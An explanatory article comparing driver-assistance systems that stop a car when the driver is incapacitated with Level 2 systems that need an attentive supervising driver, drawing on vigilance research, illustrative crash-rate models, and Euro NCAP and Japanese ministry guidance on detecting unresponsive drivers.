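# Driver assistance that takes over from an incapacitated driver, compared with driver assistance that needs an attentive one

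## Two ways to divide driving between a person and a machine

Driver assistance refers to vehicle systems that help a person steer, brake, keep a distance or notice danger while that person remains the driver. Manufacturers can design it in two ways. A takeover system lets a person drive and stops the vehicle if that person becomes unable to drive because of sudden illness, loss of consciousness or sleep. A supervised driving system steers and controls speed continuously while a person watches the road and corrects the system. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist is a takeover system. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are supervised driving systems.

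A driver faints on a motorway at 70 mph, about 31 metres a second. Until then the driver has done all the steering and braking, while the car's takeover system has only checked for signs that somebody is still driving. When those signs stop, the system sounds warnings, gets no response, and brakes the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. In this car the person drives, and the machine monitors the person and has to detect and respond to the person's failure.

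In a different car on the same road, the driver is healthy, awake and bored. A supervised driving system has steered and kept its distance for forty minutes without a mistake. It then fails to recognise a broken-down car in the lane ahead, and it gives no warning because it has not detected an obstacle. Here the machine is driving and the person is watching, so the person has to catch the machine's failure. Stopping from 70 mph by braking at 5 metres per second squared takes about 98 metres, so a driver braking at that rate must start by the time the broken-down car is three seconds away. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which contains the United Nations' approval rules for supervised driving systems, counts a collision risk as imminent once braking more gently than that can no longer prevent the crash.

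The two scenes differ in what happens when a problem goes unnoticed. If the takeover system fails to notice the faint, the car is no worse off than an ordinary car whose driver has fainted. (The system can also do harm by stopping a car whose driver was fine, which is a false intervention.) If the bored driver fails to notice the broken-down car, the result may be a crash that the same driver would have avoided while steering by hand. It is hard to measure how often that happens, but there is reason to worry, because people get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

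### The building blocks

Both designs use the same few functions, but the industry has given them many names. AAA, the American motoring organisation, found that a car buyer may encounter as many as 20 names for a single feature. Consumer Reports' *Clearing the Confusion About Advanced Car-Safety Feature Names* provides a standard list of names, which the magazine drew up with AAA, the engineering body SAE International and several other groups.

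Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has set and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind the vehicle ahead. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US federal accident investigators on two BlueCruise crashes, Ford designed the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. "Stationary" covers any vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford wanted to avoid false alarms, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The system can therefore miss a broken-down car without malfunctioning, because Ford chose to risk that error rather than unnecessary braking.

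Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of its lane. Lane keeping assistance, despite its similar name, only nudges the steering when the car approaches or crosses a lane line. Confusion between the two appears even in teaching material, and the National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) lists it among the errors educators should look for.

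Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is about to happen and the driver has not reacted, or adds force when the driver brakes too weakly. On the Mach-E, it acts only when the radar and camera together give high confidence that the hazard is real.

Driver monitoring estimates whether the person is attentive and able to drive. Direct monitoring tracks the eyes and head, usually with a camera. Indirect monitoring infers the driver's state from steering input or from how the car sways in its lane. Ford uses both. While BlueCruise is on, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. The first alert comes after the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 156 metres. Ford's separate drowsiness alert detects variability in steering, so it works only while a person is steering.

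### Where Level 2 sits

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classifies systems by how much of the driving they perform on a sustained basis and what they leave to the person. Adaptive cruise control and lane centring, running together, make a Level 2 system.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
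| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2: partial | Steers and controls speed, continuously | Watches the road throughout and corrects the machine |
| 3: conditional | Does all the driving under certain conditions | May attend to other things, but must resume control on request |
| 4: high | Does all the driving within a set area or set conditions | Nothing, inside those limits |

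Level 5 is Level 4 without the limits. For the person in the seat, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is by far the largest. Systems at Level 3 and above must recognise for themselves every situation they cannot handle. A Level 2 system need not, even though it may drive for many miles without needing help. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Pratt calculated that a car at 65 mph covers roughly 100 feet every second, so a Level 3 system that gives a distracted person 15 seconds of warning has to spot trouble about 1,500 feet ahead. At Level 2 the driver may get a second or two of warning, or none if the system has not seen the danger.

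SAE assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the driver behaves. In its example, a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. According to the organization's one-page chart, SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), people are driving even with their feet off the pedals. "Level 2" therefore means that the driver is required to watch the road, but it doesn't indicate whether drivers do.

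A takeover system does not fit well on this scale. While it is on standby and a person does all the driving, the car is at Level 0. When it acts, it steers and brakes with nobody supervising, but only to end the journey. Nerad (2020), in *What is Automatic Emergency Stop Assistance?*, called such a function a perfect example of Level 2, which seems wrong because Level 2 requires a supervising driver.

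### "Passive", "active" and "takeover"

"Passive" and "active" already have established meanings, so they would be confusing names for the takeover design, which waits, and the supervised design, which drives all the time. Engineers use "passive safety" for seat belts, airbags and anything else that protects people once a crash is under way, and "active safety" for systems that help to prevent one. SAE International therefore counts automatic emergency braking as active safety, although it spends nearly all its time waiting. In the Consumer Reports list, "active driving assistance" means Level 2, and the nearest thing to a takeover system is called a "driver re-engagement system".

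Regulators and investigators use "active" and "passive" in other senses. UNECE defines a supervised driving system as in active mode when it is helping to steer and control speed, and in passive mode when it is on and ready but producing no control output. The NTSB calls speed assistance passive if it only warns a speeding driver, and active if it makes the accelerator harder to press or limits the car's speed.

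"Takeover" causes more confusion because it has two opposite meanings. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. In every clip, the assistance system disengages and the person drives again, which is the usual sense in research on driver behavior. In *CARPAL* (Huang, McGill and colleagues, 2020), the machine must decide whether to take over from the human. Volkswagen also uses the verb this way when it describes a car taking over from an incapacitated driver. The simplest remedy is to use "takeover" only for the machine and to say that a person "resumes control".

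Even with the terms defined, the moment when the driver takes back control can be hard to pinpoint. Wang and Zhou found that 65.6% of drivers who braked or steered to resume control began doing so before the system switched off, so the driver and the system briefly acted on the car at the same time.

### Background systems that react to the road

With automatic emergency braking, as with a takeover system, a person drives and the machine steps in. Emergency braking reacts to an obstacle, whether the driver is unconscious, looking at a phone, or attentive but mistaken. A takeover system reacts to the driver's condition, so it can act even on an empty road. If a driver faints, emergency braking may prevent or soften a collision with the lorry ahead, but by itself it can't stop the car from drifting towards the verge.

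Huang and colleagues, at Toyota Research Institute and MIT, have also tried a trigger that depends on both the road and the driver's likely next move. They worked on "parallel autonomy", in which the machine monitors a human driver and intervenes before something unsafe happens. Their software predicts a set of paths that the driver may follow over the next few seconds, while a backup planner supplies safer alternatives. Each path has a score, or utility, which is higher if the path stays farther from obstacles and closer to what the driver seems to intend. In the team's example of a decision rule, the machine takes over only if the predicted human paths have a lower average score than the backup paths and the variance of each set of scores is below a fixed limit.

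The condition on variance is meant to prevent false interventions. When the software cannot confidently predict what the driver will do, it does not intervene. The rule does not depend on the driver's health, so a healthy person about to clip a parked car and an unconscious person on the same path would get the same response.

Toyota Research Institute called background systems of this broad kind Guardian, and Pratt described anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of it. A takeover system in the strict sense is narrower, since it acts when the driver becomes incapacitated rather than when the road becomes dangerous.

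### One car, both designs

Guardian had a counterpart called Chauffeur, Toyota's name for systems that drive all the time. According to Pratt, the two used basically the same perception and planning software and differed in when it engaged.

Volkswagen's cars on sale use some of the same functions for both kinds of assistance. The second version of Emergency Assist combines four existing functions. The adaptive cruise control's radar keeps the car from hitting the vehicle ahead. The system steers using the lane camera and the parking system's access to the power steering, and a side radar checks the traffic behind before a lane change. *Travel Assist*, Volkswagen's supervised driving system, also uses adaptive cruise control and lane assistance.

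Some rules require a car to combine the two kinds of assistance. Under UN Regulation No 171, a car with a supervised driving system must also have automatic emergency braking. If the driver doesn't respond to all the warnings, the system must activate a "risk mitigation function", the UN's term for a takeover function, and bring the car to a safe stop. BlueCruise on the Mach-E also brakes at the end of its warnings, either to about 6 mph or to a complete stop, but Ford let drivers use it with automatic emergency braking off.

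Carmakers have often sold takeover functions as add-ons to supervised driving systems. Nerad observed in 2020 that emergency stopping typically came in an option package with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Audi's US version works at any speed while the car's lane guidance is on, but only above 40 mph while the person steers. This pattern is somewhat odd, because a driver who never uses lane guidance can faint as easily as one who does.

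A backup system that uses the same kinds of sensor as the system it backs up can also share its weaknesses. On the Mach-E, automatic emergency braking backs up adaptive cruise control, but both rely on radar and cameras. Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of such systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed and at night. Both systems can therefore miss the same broken-down car for much the same reason, which leaves the driver as the only check that does not depend on those sensors.

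*Volkswagen Seems To Be The First Automaker With A System*, an opinion piece in The Autopian, describes the takeover design as a sort of "inverted Level 2" because it reverses the division of labour between person and machine. The equipment can stay the same. When an Audi driver turns on lane guidance at 70 mph, the car switches from the takeover design to the one that needs an attentive driver, with the same sensors and brakes and the emergency function still available. Before the switch, the person drives and the machine detects if the driving stops. Afterwards, the person has to pay continuous attention to the road, even though the machine almost never needs help.

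## What theory predicts about human supervisors and machine backups

Radar operators, pilots and chemical plant staff supervised machines that seldom fail long before drivers did, and psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1940s. Their findings give reason to expect problems with supervised driving systems, though how serious these would be is less clear. The findings also help in building a simple model of each design, in which risk depends on how often one party fails and how often the other doesn't catch the failure.

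### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of the job, a pointer like a clock hand moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants had to report the double jumps. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* says there were 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* says about 12 per half-hour.

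Mackworth had some people watch for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Performance fell sharply after about 30 minutes and stayed low, but the break restored it fully. In another condition, participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their performance then improved sharply. Warning some participants to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, conclude that interruptions and feedback helped but urging people to be attentive did not. If so, a line in the owner's manual telling drivers to watch the road probably does little, but an alert that interrupts them might do more.

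The decline is well known, but its size is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed partly to tired eyes. He thought the evidence was weak because most experimenters gave participants little practice and few measured how visible the signal was to a fresh observer. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's more radical criticism that experimenters create the decline by forcing people to keep watch. They reply that it also appears in realistic studies of automated driving and in military surveillance. But in one study they mention, people reading mammograms, where a miss could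 be fatal, did not get worse at detecting cancer over time.

Researchers also disagree about what declines. A watcher may become less able to tell a signal from the background (a loss of sensitivity) or may demand stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Klein and Feltmate find that the criterion usually becomes stricter, while some apparent losses of sensitivity may be statistical artefacts or brief lapses in which the person stops responding. A driver with a stricter criterion might see the gap to the car ahead closing but wait before deciding that the machine has failed.

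People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun found this in a 1969 experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. The larger disk appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. One explanation is that people overestimate at first how common signals are, then report them less often as they learn the true rate. Even the rarest signals in the experiment were far more common than the failures of a decent driving system. A machine that misses a hazard once in 10,000 km does so once every 100 hours at 100 km/h, whereas Mackworth's participants had at least 24 signals an hour.

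### Bainbridge on the leftover tasks

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied this research to process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, including checking that the automation works. Bainbridge thought it "humanly impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for unlikely abnormalities for more than about half an hour. This goes beyond the evidence, since people in vigilance experiments miss more signals as time passes but don't stop detecting them.

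Bainbridge's remedy was automatic alarms, "even alarms on alarms" if necessary, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. The problem is worse in a car, because the system cannot sound an alarm about an obstacle it has not detected.

She describes two more problems that arise when a person resumes control. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of force and timing, so a formerly skilled operator who has spent months monitoring may be clumsy just when the situation calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need time to work out what the process is doing. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, while a driver may have three seconds. Drivers who supervise on motorways but steer by hand in town will presumably keep more of their skill than full-time plant monitors, so the lack of time to understand the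 situation seems the more serious problem for them.

Bainbridge also warned that making people perform a task does not ensure that they pay attention. Plants made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but operators wrote down the numbers without taking them in. Requiring drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel could have the same weakness.

Her advice on failures depends on how fast they develop and whether the process can stop:

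- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically.
- If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong and shut it down.
- If the failure develops within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do. Where engineers cannot provide one and the costs of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

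An undetected obstacle at 70 mph belongs in the last group, yet a supervised driving system leaves the response to the driver. A driver fainting at the wheel is closer to the first group because a car, unlike an aircraft, can stop, although stopping in a live motorway lane is neither simple nor safe. Bainbridge also discussed machines that check on people, including William Rouse's 1981 suggestion that a computer could monitor operators' eye movements, as driver-monitoring cameras now do.

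### Too much trust and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three problems in how people use and design automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving people with whatever tasks remain. Misuse is the obvious danger for supervised driving systems, while takeover systems are more exposed to disuse, because a driver whose car has once stopped for no reason may well switch the function off.

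Psychologists often call overreliance complacency, which is slightly unfair because it is reasonable to rely on a machine that nearly always works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, and for others it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. People were much worse at noticing the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability was constant. However, they had other tasks competing for their attention, while a supervising driver has less to do unless they start using a phone.

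In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) used a similar aviation task and found that realistic levels of automation reliability severely impaired monitoring. With a highly reliable system, monitoring kept getting worse as people gained experience, and people with more trust in automation monitored it less well. If this carries over to cars, drivers may supervise a system better when it is new to them than after a year of use.

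Handing the work back to people from time to time is a better way to keep them attentive than making the machine erratic. An erratic machine would keep people checking it, but nobody would want to sell such a car, and Bainbridge warned that adding artificial failures destroys trust. The computational model in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces both the complacency effect and the benefit of returning control to the operator at intervals. Bainbridge also suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. The takeover design applies this remedy fully, because the person does all the driving until incapacitated.

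### Boredom or exhaustion

Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) set out two rival explanations for why people get worse at watching the longer they do it. On the underload account, the task is so undemanding that arousal drops and attention drifts. On the overload account, watching uses up mental capacity faster than the person can restore it.

The underload account fits most people's experience of a dull motorway. Hemmerich and colleagues cite findings that support it. People have done worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, have reported more wandering thoughts as a session went on, and have improved when experimenters made the task more varied or engaging. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, apply the account to supervised driving, where the motorway is monotonous and the driver has very little to do.

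Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, point out that drivers have had trouble after only a few minutes of automation, too soon for fatigue to build up. They proposed that underload, or having too little to do, can reduce attention on its own. If so, short trips would offer less protection than would be expected from Mackworth's half-hour.

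The case for overload begins with people's reports of heavy workload and growing distress during these tasks, especially the harder ones. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), reviewed behavioural, neural and questionnaire evidence against the older view that watching takes little effort. Grier et al. (2003) likewise link failures to a decline in the resources for processing information rather than to low arousal. Helton and Russell (2015) defend a narrower version, in which people deplete specific executive resources rather than a general reserve of willpower. In the experiments that Hemmerich and colleagues cite in support of overload, performance declined more steeply on harder tasks, and lack of sleep also made it worse.

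Both accounts support giving supervising drivers breaks, but they conflict on whether designers should give them more to do. If the problem is boredom, drivers need more tasks, perhaps a share of the steering or regular questions about the traffic. If the problem is exhaustion, extra tasks will wear them out sooner, and designers should instead make hazards easier to see and shorten the periods of supervision.

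Both explanations could be partly right. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance fell under light and heavy mental load but held up under moderate load, although a later attempt did not fully replicate this result. Other theorists think that mental resources stay constant while people become less willing or able to direct them at the task. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation is enough. The practical consequence for driving may be much the same whichever explanation is correct. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021), a person in this state is vulnerable to both distraction and drowsiness, and a driver is then likely to turn to something other than the road.

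People who drive by hand can also lose vigilance. Hemmerich and colleagues' example of a low-intensity vigilance task is driving down a long, straight highway with little traffic. Steering keeps a driver more involved than supervising would, but a takeover system does nothing about the ordinary risks of boredom and fatigue until the driver falls asleep.

### Two failures in a supervised car

A supervised car crashes when the machine misses a hazard and the person then misses it too, or reacts too late. This gives a simple formula:

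crash rate = *m* × *h*

Here *m* is the number of mistakes the machine makes per kilometre that will cause a crash unless somebody corrects them, and *h* is the chance that the person fails to correct one. Improving the machine lowers *m*, but research on rare signals and reliable automation suggests that *h* will then rise, because the person has less reason to expect a failure and less practice in dealing with one.

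The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and describe no real system.

| Machine | Machine misses a hazard once per | Person misses it too | Crash once per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 km | 1 time in 1,000 | 10 million km |
| 10 times better | 100,000 km | 1 time in 50 | 5 million km |
| 100 times better | 1 million km | 1 time in 5 | 5 million km |
| 1,000 times better | 10 million km | Every time | 10 million km |

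The machine in the second row is ten times better than the original, but its supervisor is twenty times as likely to miss a mistake, so the crash rate doubles. In general, making the machine *k* times better reduces crashes only if the person becomes less than *k* times as likely to miss its mistakes. The experiments support a rise in *h*, but not specifically a twentyfold one. A laboratory study could not easily keep people watching for a signal that comes once in 1,000 hours.

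The rate *h* is the person's miss rate for only the hazards that the machine has missed, which are not a random sample. Some are easy for a person to see, such as a stationary car in clear daylight that the software has filtered out, but others, such as an unlit car at night, are hard for both. Suppose the person misses 1 hazard in 1,000 in good conditions and 1 in 20 in bad ones, and half of the machine's misses happen in bad conditions. The average is then about 1 in 39, roughly 25 times the rate in good conditions. A manufacturer that measured drivers only in good conditions would greatly underestimate the crash rate.

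The formula also leaves out crashes that a supervisor causes by swerving or braking when the machine was driving safely. Such errors would add to the total, though there seems little reason to think they are common.

A person and a machine together may still do better than a person alone, and the model allows for this. Suppose that somebody driving by hand on the same roads crashes once per 2 million km. Every row of the table has a lower crash rate than that, including the two in which a better machine leads to more crashes than the original. With the machine in the second row, supervised driving becomes more dangerous than manual driving only if the person misses more than 1 in 20 of the machine's mistakes. Vigilance theory cannot predict whether real drivers miss more than that. Researchers can answer the question partly with simulator experiments and, in principle, fully with crash statistics.

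However, unassisted manual driving is a weak standard of comparison. If automatic emergency braking prevented half of the manual driver's crashes, the rate would fall to one per 4 million km. If it prevented 80%, the rate would fall to one per 10 million km, which equals the best rows of the table. Real systems may not prevent this many crashes on fast roads because their sensors are limited. Still, a buyer can get some of the benefit of a machine backup while remaining an attentive driver.

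A good enough machine does make the human factor unimportant. In the last row, nobody needs to catch anything, so the crash rate is *m* and falls in proportion as the machine improves. But the machine had to become 1,000 times better to get there, and on these figures the crash rate never fell below its starting level along the way. In the model, each improvement could still reduce crashes if *h* rose slowly enough. But even if the supervised system at the start and the unsupervised one at the end are both safe, the stages in between can be more dangerous.

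Drivers would struggle to tell from experience which stage their car had reached. For someone who drives 15,000 km a year, the original machine would fail about every eight months, the one in the second row about every seven years, and the one in the last row less than once every 600 years. After two years without a failure, the last two machines would look the same to their owners, and the second might look the same too.

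### The matching model for a takeover system

With a takeover system the person's failure comes first. The car already has an ordinary crash rate, and a small part of it comes from drivers who faint, fall ill or fall asleep. The system can remove some of that part, but its false interventions can add crashes:

crash rate = *r* + (*f* × *u*) + (*s* × *d*)

The term *r* covers all crashes unrelated to incapacitation. Drivers become incapacitated *f* times per kilometre, and the system misses a share *u* of these cases. False interventions happen *s* times per kilometre, and each has a chance *d* of causing a crash. For simplicity, we assume that every incapacitated driver crashes unless the system acts and that every case it catches ends safely. Without the system, the crash rate is then *r* + *f*. If the system never intervenes, *u* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the rate doesn't change.

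The manual driver from before has one crash per 2 million km, or 500 per billion km. If incapacitation causes 1% of these, or five, a system that catches 80% of those cases prevents four. If the system also makes one false stop per 10 million km, and one false stop in 100 leads to a crash, it adds one crash per billion km. The total then falls from 500 to 497. These numbers are illustrative too.

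If false stops are ten times as common, they cause ten crashes instead of one and the total rises to 506. On these assumptions, the system causes as many crashes as it prevents at one false stop per 2.5 million km. Heavy trucks need a separate calculation because they are harder for other traffic to avoid, which would change the harm from both false stops and uncaught faints.

A takeover system offers only a small gain because it addresses a small part of the risk. It does not help a driver who is awake and misjudges a bend. Its possible harm is also small if false interventions stay rare, which is the design's main theoretical attraction. A supervised driving system affects nearly every kilometre of a trip, so it could prevent or cause far more crashes than a takeover system.

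False interventions also affect trust, through what Parasuraman and Riley call the base rate, which is how often the condition an alarm is meant to detect occurs. In the example, the system makes 100 false stops and four justified ones per billion km, so 96% of its stops are mistakes even though it does more good than harm. Drivers who experience or hear about the false stops may turn the system off, which would return them to 500 crashes per billion km.

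A takeover system can keep *s* low by warning before it acts, which lets a healthy driver cancel the intervention by responding. A false stop therefore also requires two failures, a false detection by the machine and a missed warning by a healthy driver. If the machine wrongly suspects incapacitation once per 100,000 km and healthy drivers miss 1 in 100 warnings, there is one false stop per 10 million km, the rate assumed above. The driver only has to react to a loud alarm, which is much easier than noticing a hazard without one.

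### Drivers who expect to be rescued

The takeover model assumes that people drive as they did before, but they might take more risks. Risk compensation is the idea that people who feel better protected accept more danger, for instance by driving faster because the car has good brakes. A tired driver who trusts the car to stop itself might keep driving for another hour instead of pulling over, and someone with a condition that causes blackouts might keep driving for longer than is wise.

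In the model this raises *f*. With the figures above, drivers would have to become incapacitated four times as often to cancel the system's benefit. That is a large change in behaviour, and much of *f*, such as first heart attacks, is outside drivers' control. Sleep is the main exception. If the system caught only 40% of cases, a rise in incapacitation of about a third would be enough to cancel its benefit.

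The objection is more serious if drivers also compensate during ordinary driving. Since *r* is much larger than *f*, a rise of about 0.6% in the other crashes would cancel the gain. Such compensation seems unlikely for a function that acts only when the driver is unconscious, asleep or otherwise incapable, because it doesn't help somebody who takes a corner too fast. It becomes more plausible if advertising presents the function as general protection against crashes, or if the same car also steers itself at the press of a button.

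Supervised driving systems encourage something similar on a larger scale. Drivers get help from them on every trip, and Bailey's evidence suggests that trust and experience are both associated with worse monitoring. Most owners of a takeover system will never see it stop the car, so they have little chance to learn to depend on it. Being rescued is also unpleasant, because the trip ends at the roadside or in a live lane with the hazard lights on. A supervised driving system will keep the car in its lane while the driver looks at a phone, whereas a takeover system gives that driver only alarms.

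## How a takeover system recognises an incapacitated driver and stops the vehicle

A takeover system uses alarms both to alert the driver and to check for incapacity, since a driver who ignores them may be unable to respond. The system then stops the car with its hazard lights on, and may also unlock the doors and call the emergency services. Waiting longer before intervening reduces false interventions, but if the driver is unconscious, the car travels further with nobody in control.

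### Button, steering wheel or camera

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, attributes 200 to 300 crashes a year in Japan to drivers who suddenly became unfit to drive. It issued guidelines for takeover systems in 2016, 2018 and 2019. MLIT's summary of the guidelines, *ドライバー異常時対応システムについて*, says an incapacitated driver can be detected either by somebody pressing a button or by the vehicle automatically checking for a collapsed posture, closed eyes or a lack of steering.

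The button is the simplest method. A driver who feels faint can press it, and so can a passenger who sees the driver slump. Large sightseeing coaches with such buttons went on sale in Japan in July 2018. False interventions should be rare, since the system does not have to infer the driver's health. A passenger may also recognise a condition that sensors would miss, such as confusion in a driver who is sitting upright with both hands on the wheel. But somebody conscious has to be within reach of the button, so it cannot help a driver who faints without warning while alone in the car.

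Missing steering input is easy to detect automatically, because a car with lane centring usually has sensors in the steering already. Emergency Assist in cars from Škoda, a Volkswagen brand, responds when the car detects no steering movement or other driver activity for a set time. The method is indirect and can produce both misses and false alarms. Toyota's *Emergency Driving Stop System*, a page from an owner's manual, warns that the system may not recognise an unresponsive driver who is leaning on the steering wheel, and that it may stop the car of a conscious driver who deliberately leaves the controls alone. Missing the leaning driver seems more worrying, since an unconscious person may well slump forward.

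A camera observes the driver directly and can detect closed eyes within a second or two. It works less well if something hides the face. People can also lose consciousness with their eyes open, and if the head stays up too, the camera may detect nothing unusual.

Some manufacturers therefore combine the methods. Volvo Cars' *Emergency stop assist*, from the EX90 manual, describes interior cameras that track eye movement, attention, drowsiness and whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. According to Kia's *Determination of unresponsive driver*, the car makes an emergency stop if the driver ignores either a hands-off warning or a warning to look ahead. A second trigger catches some cases that the first misses, but it also adds false alarms.

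### Euro NCAP's thresholds

Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, has put numbers on the diagnosis. Under the July version of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car may classify a driver as unresponsive in either of two situations:

- The driver's gaze does not return to the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning.
- The driver's eyes have been closed for 6 seconds or more.

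Manufacturers may use other signs to diagnose incapacity sooner. The distraction warning comes after the driver has looked away for three or four seconds, so looking away from the road and closing the eyes both lead to the diagnosis after about six or seven seconds.

The gaze rule also classifies a healthy driver as unresponsive if they keep reading a phone for three seconds after the warning, though further alarms should give them a chance to look up before the car stops. Closed eyes count as a microsleep after one or two seconds and as sleep after three, both of which are stages before unresponsiveness. In both cases the car must warn the driver at once, and more urgently than it would for distraction.

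A car that meets the requirements for unresponsive drivers earns 2 of the 25 points for driver monitoring, compared with 5 for dealing with phone use. The 2 points are for the intervention, so a manufacturer cannot earn them by adding another warning sound. A manufacturer that leaves the function out loses only 8% of the driver-monitoring score.

Euro NCAP also sets conditions for driver monitoring. It must work for drivers aged 16 to 80, by day and at night, and with face masks and beards. Euro NCAP allows it to fail because of very dark sunglasses, hats or a fringe over the eyes, provided the car tells the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working. Monitoring must be on at the start of every journey, and turning it off must take more than a single button press, which should reduce the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. In the Volvo EX90, by contrast, a driver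 who turns off the distraction alerts also turns off the emergency stops that depend on them, leaving only the stop that follows ignored hands-off warnings.

Manufacturers provide most of the evidence for these points in a dossier, and test laboratories then check a selection of driver states. The dossier must report the true positive rate, which is the share of real cases that the system detects. The protocol itself sets no limit on false interventions.

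### From the first warning to the stop

Toyota divides the process into four phases, which begin after the driver has ignored an ordinary hands-off warning:

1. A buzzer sounds intermittently and a message appears.
2. The buzzer sounds at shorter intervals and the car slowly loses speed.
3. The system decides that the driver is unresponsive. The buzzer becomes continuous and the car brakes gently to a stop in its lane.
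4. The parking brake engages, the hazard lights flash and the buzzer continues.

The car begins to slow in the second phase, before the system has established whether the driver is incapacitated. This seems a sensible compromise, because losing a little speed barely affects a healthy driver and gives a warning the driver can feel. If the driver is unconscious, the car has already started to stop. If the driver does not react to the sound, Škoda's system makes the car swerve briefly as a stronger physical warning. That might wake a sleeping driver, but it would not help someone whose heart has stopped.

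Toyota's system flashes the hazard lights only once the car is stationary, so until then the drivers behind have only the brake lights to warn them. In the EX90, the hazard lights come on while the car is stopping. MLIT's *予期せぬ運転異常に対応する安全技術を知ってみよう！* (2026), an announcement of a public information video, describes cars that flash their hazard lights, show their brake lights and sound the horn while slowing down. The ministry advises other drivers to stay calm, keep their distance and avoid sudden overtaking, because some of these cars change lanes by themselves to reach the shoulder.

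### The first seconds at 100 km/h

Suppose the driver's eyes close at 100 km/h, when the car is covering 27.8 metres every second. The system waits the full six seconds before it classifies the driver as unresponsive. It then gives a five-second warning and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, about half the rate of the firm braking in the motorway example at the start.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
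|---|---|---|
| Eyes closed, no diagnosis yet | 6 s | 167 m |
| Warning | 5 s | 139 m |
| Braking to a standstill | 11 s | 154 m |
| Total | 22 s | 460 m |

The system can save the five seconds by starting the warning before it completes the diagnosis, for instance at the first microsleep. The total is then about 17 seconds and 321 metres, and the car travels more than half of that distance at full speed.

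Steering is more urgent than braking. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it is pointing half a degree away from the direction of the road when the driver loses consciousness, it drifts sideways at 0.24 metres a second and reaches the lane line in 3.7 seconds. By the six-second threshold, it is more than half a metre over the line. On a bend with a 1,000-metre radius, a car that carries straight on reaches the line in about 1.5 seconds.

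The car must therefore start steering before the system has determined what is wrong with the driver. Euro NCAP links lane support to the driver's state for this reason. The car must be ready to prevent a lane departure as soon as it classifies the driver as distracted, drowsy or asleep, and it may also do so during shorter glances away from the road. A mistake at this stage does little harm, since a healthy driver feels at most an unnecessary nudge of the wheel. The car can then delay the stop, which is more disruptive and more dangerous, until there is stronger evidence that the driver is incapacitated.

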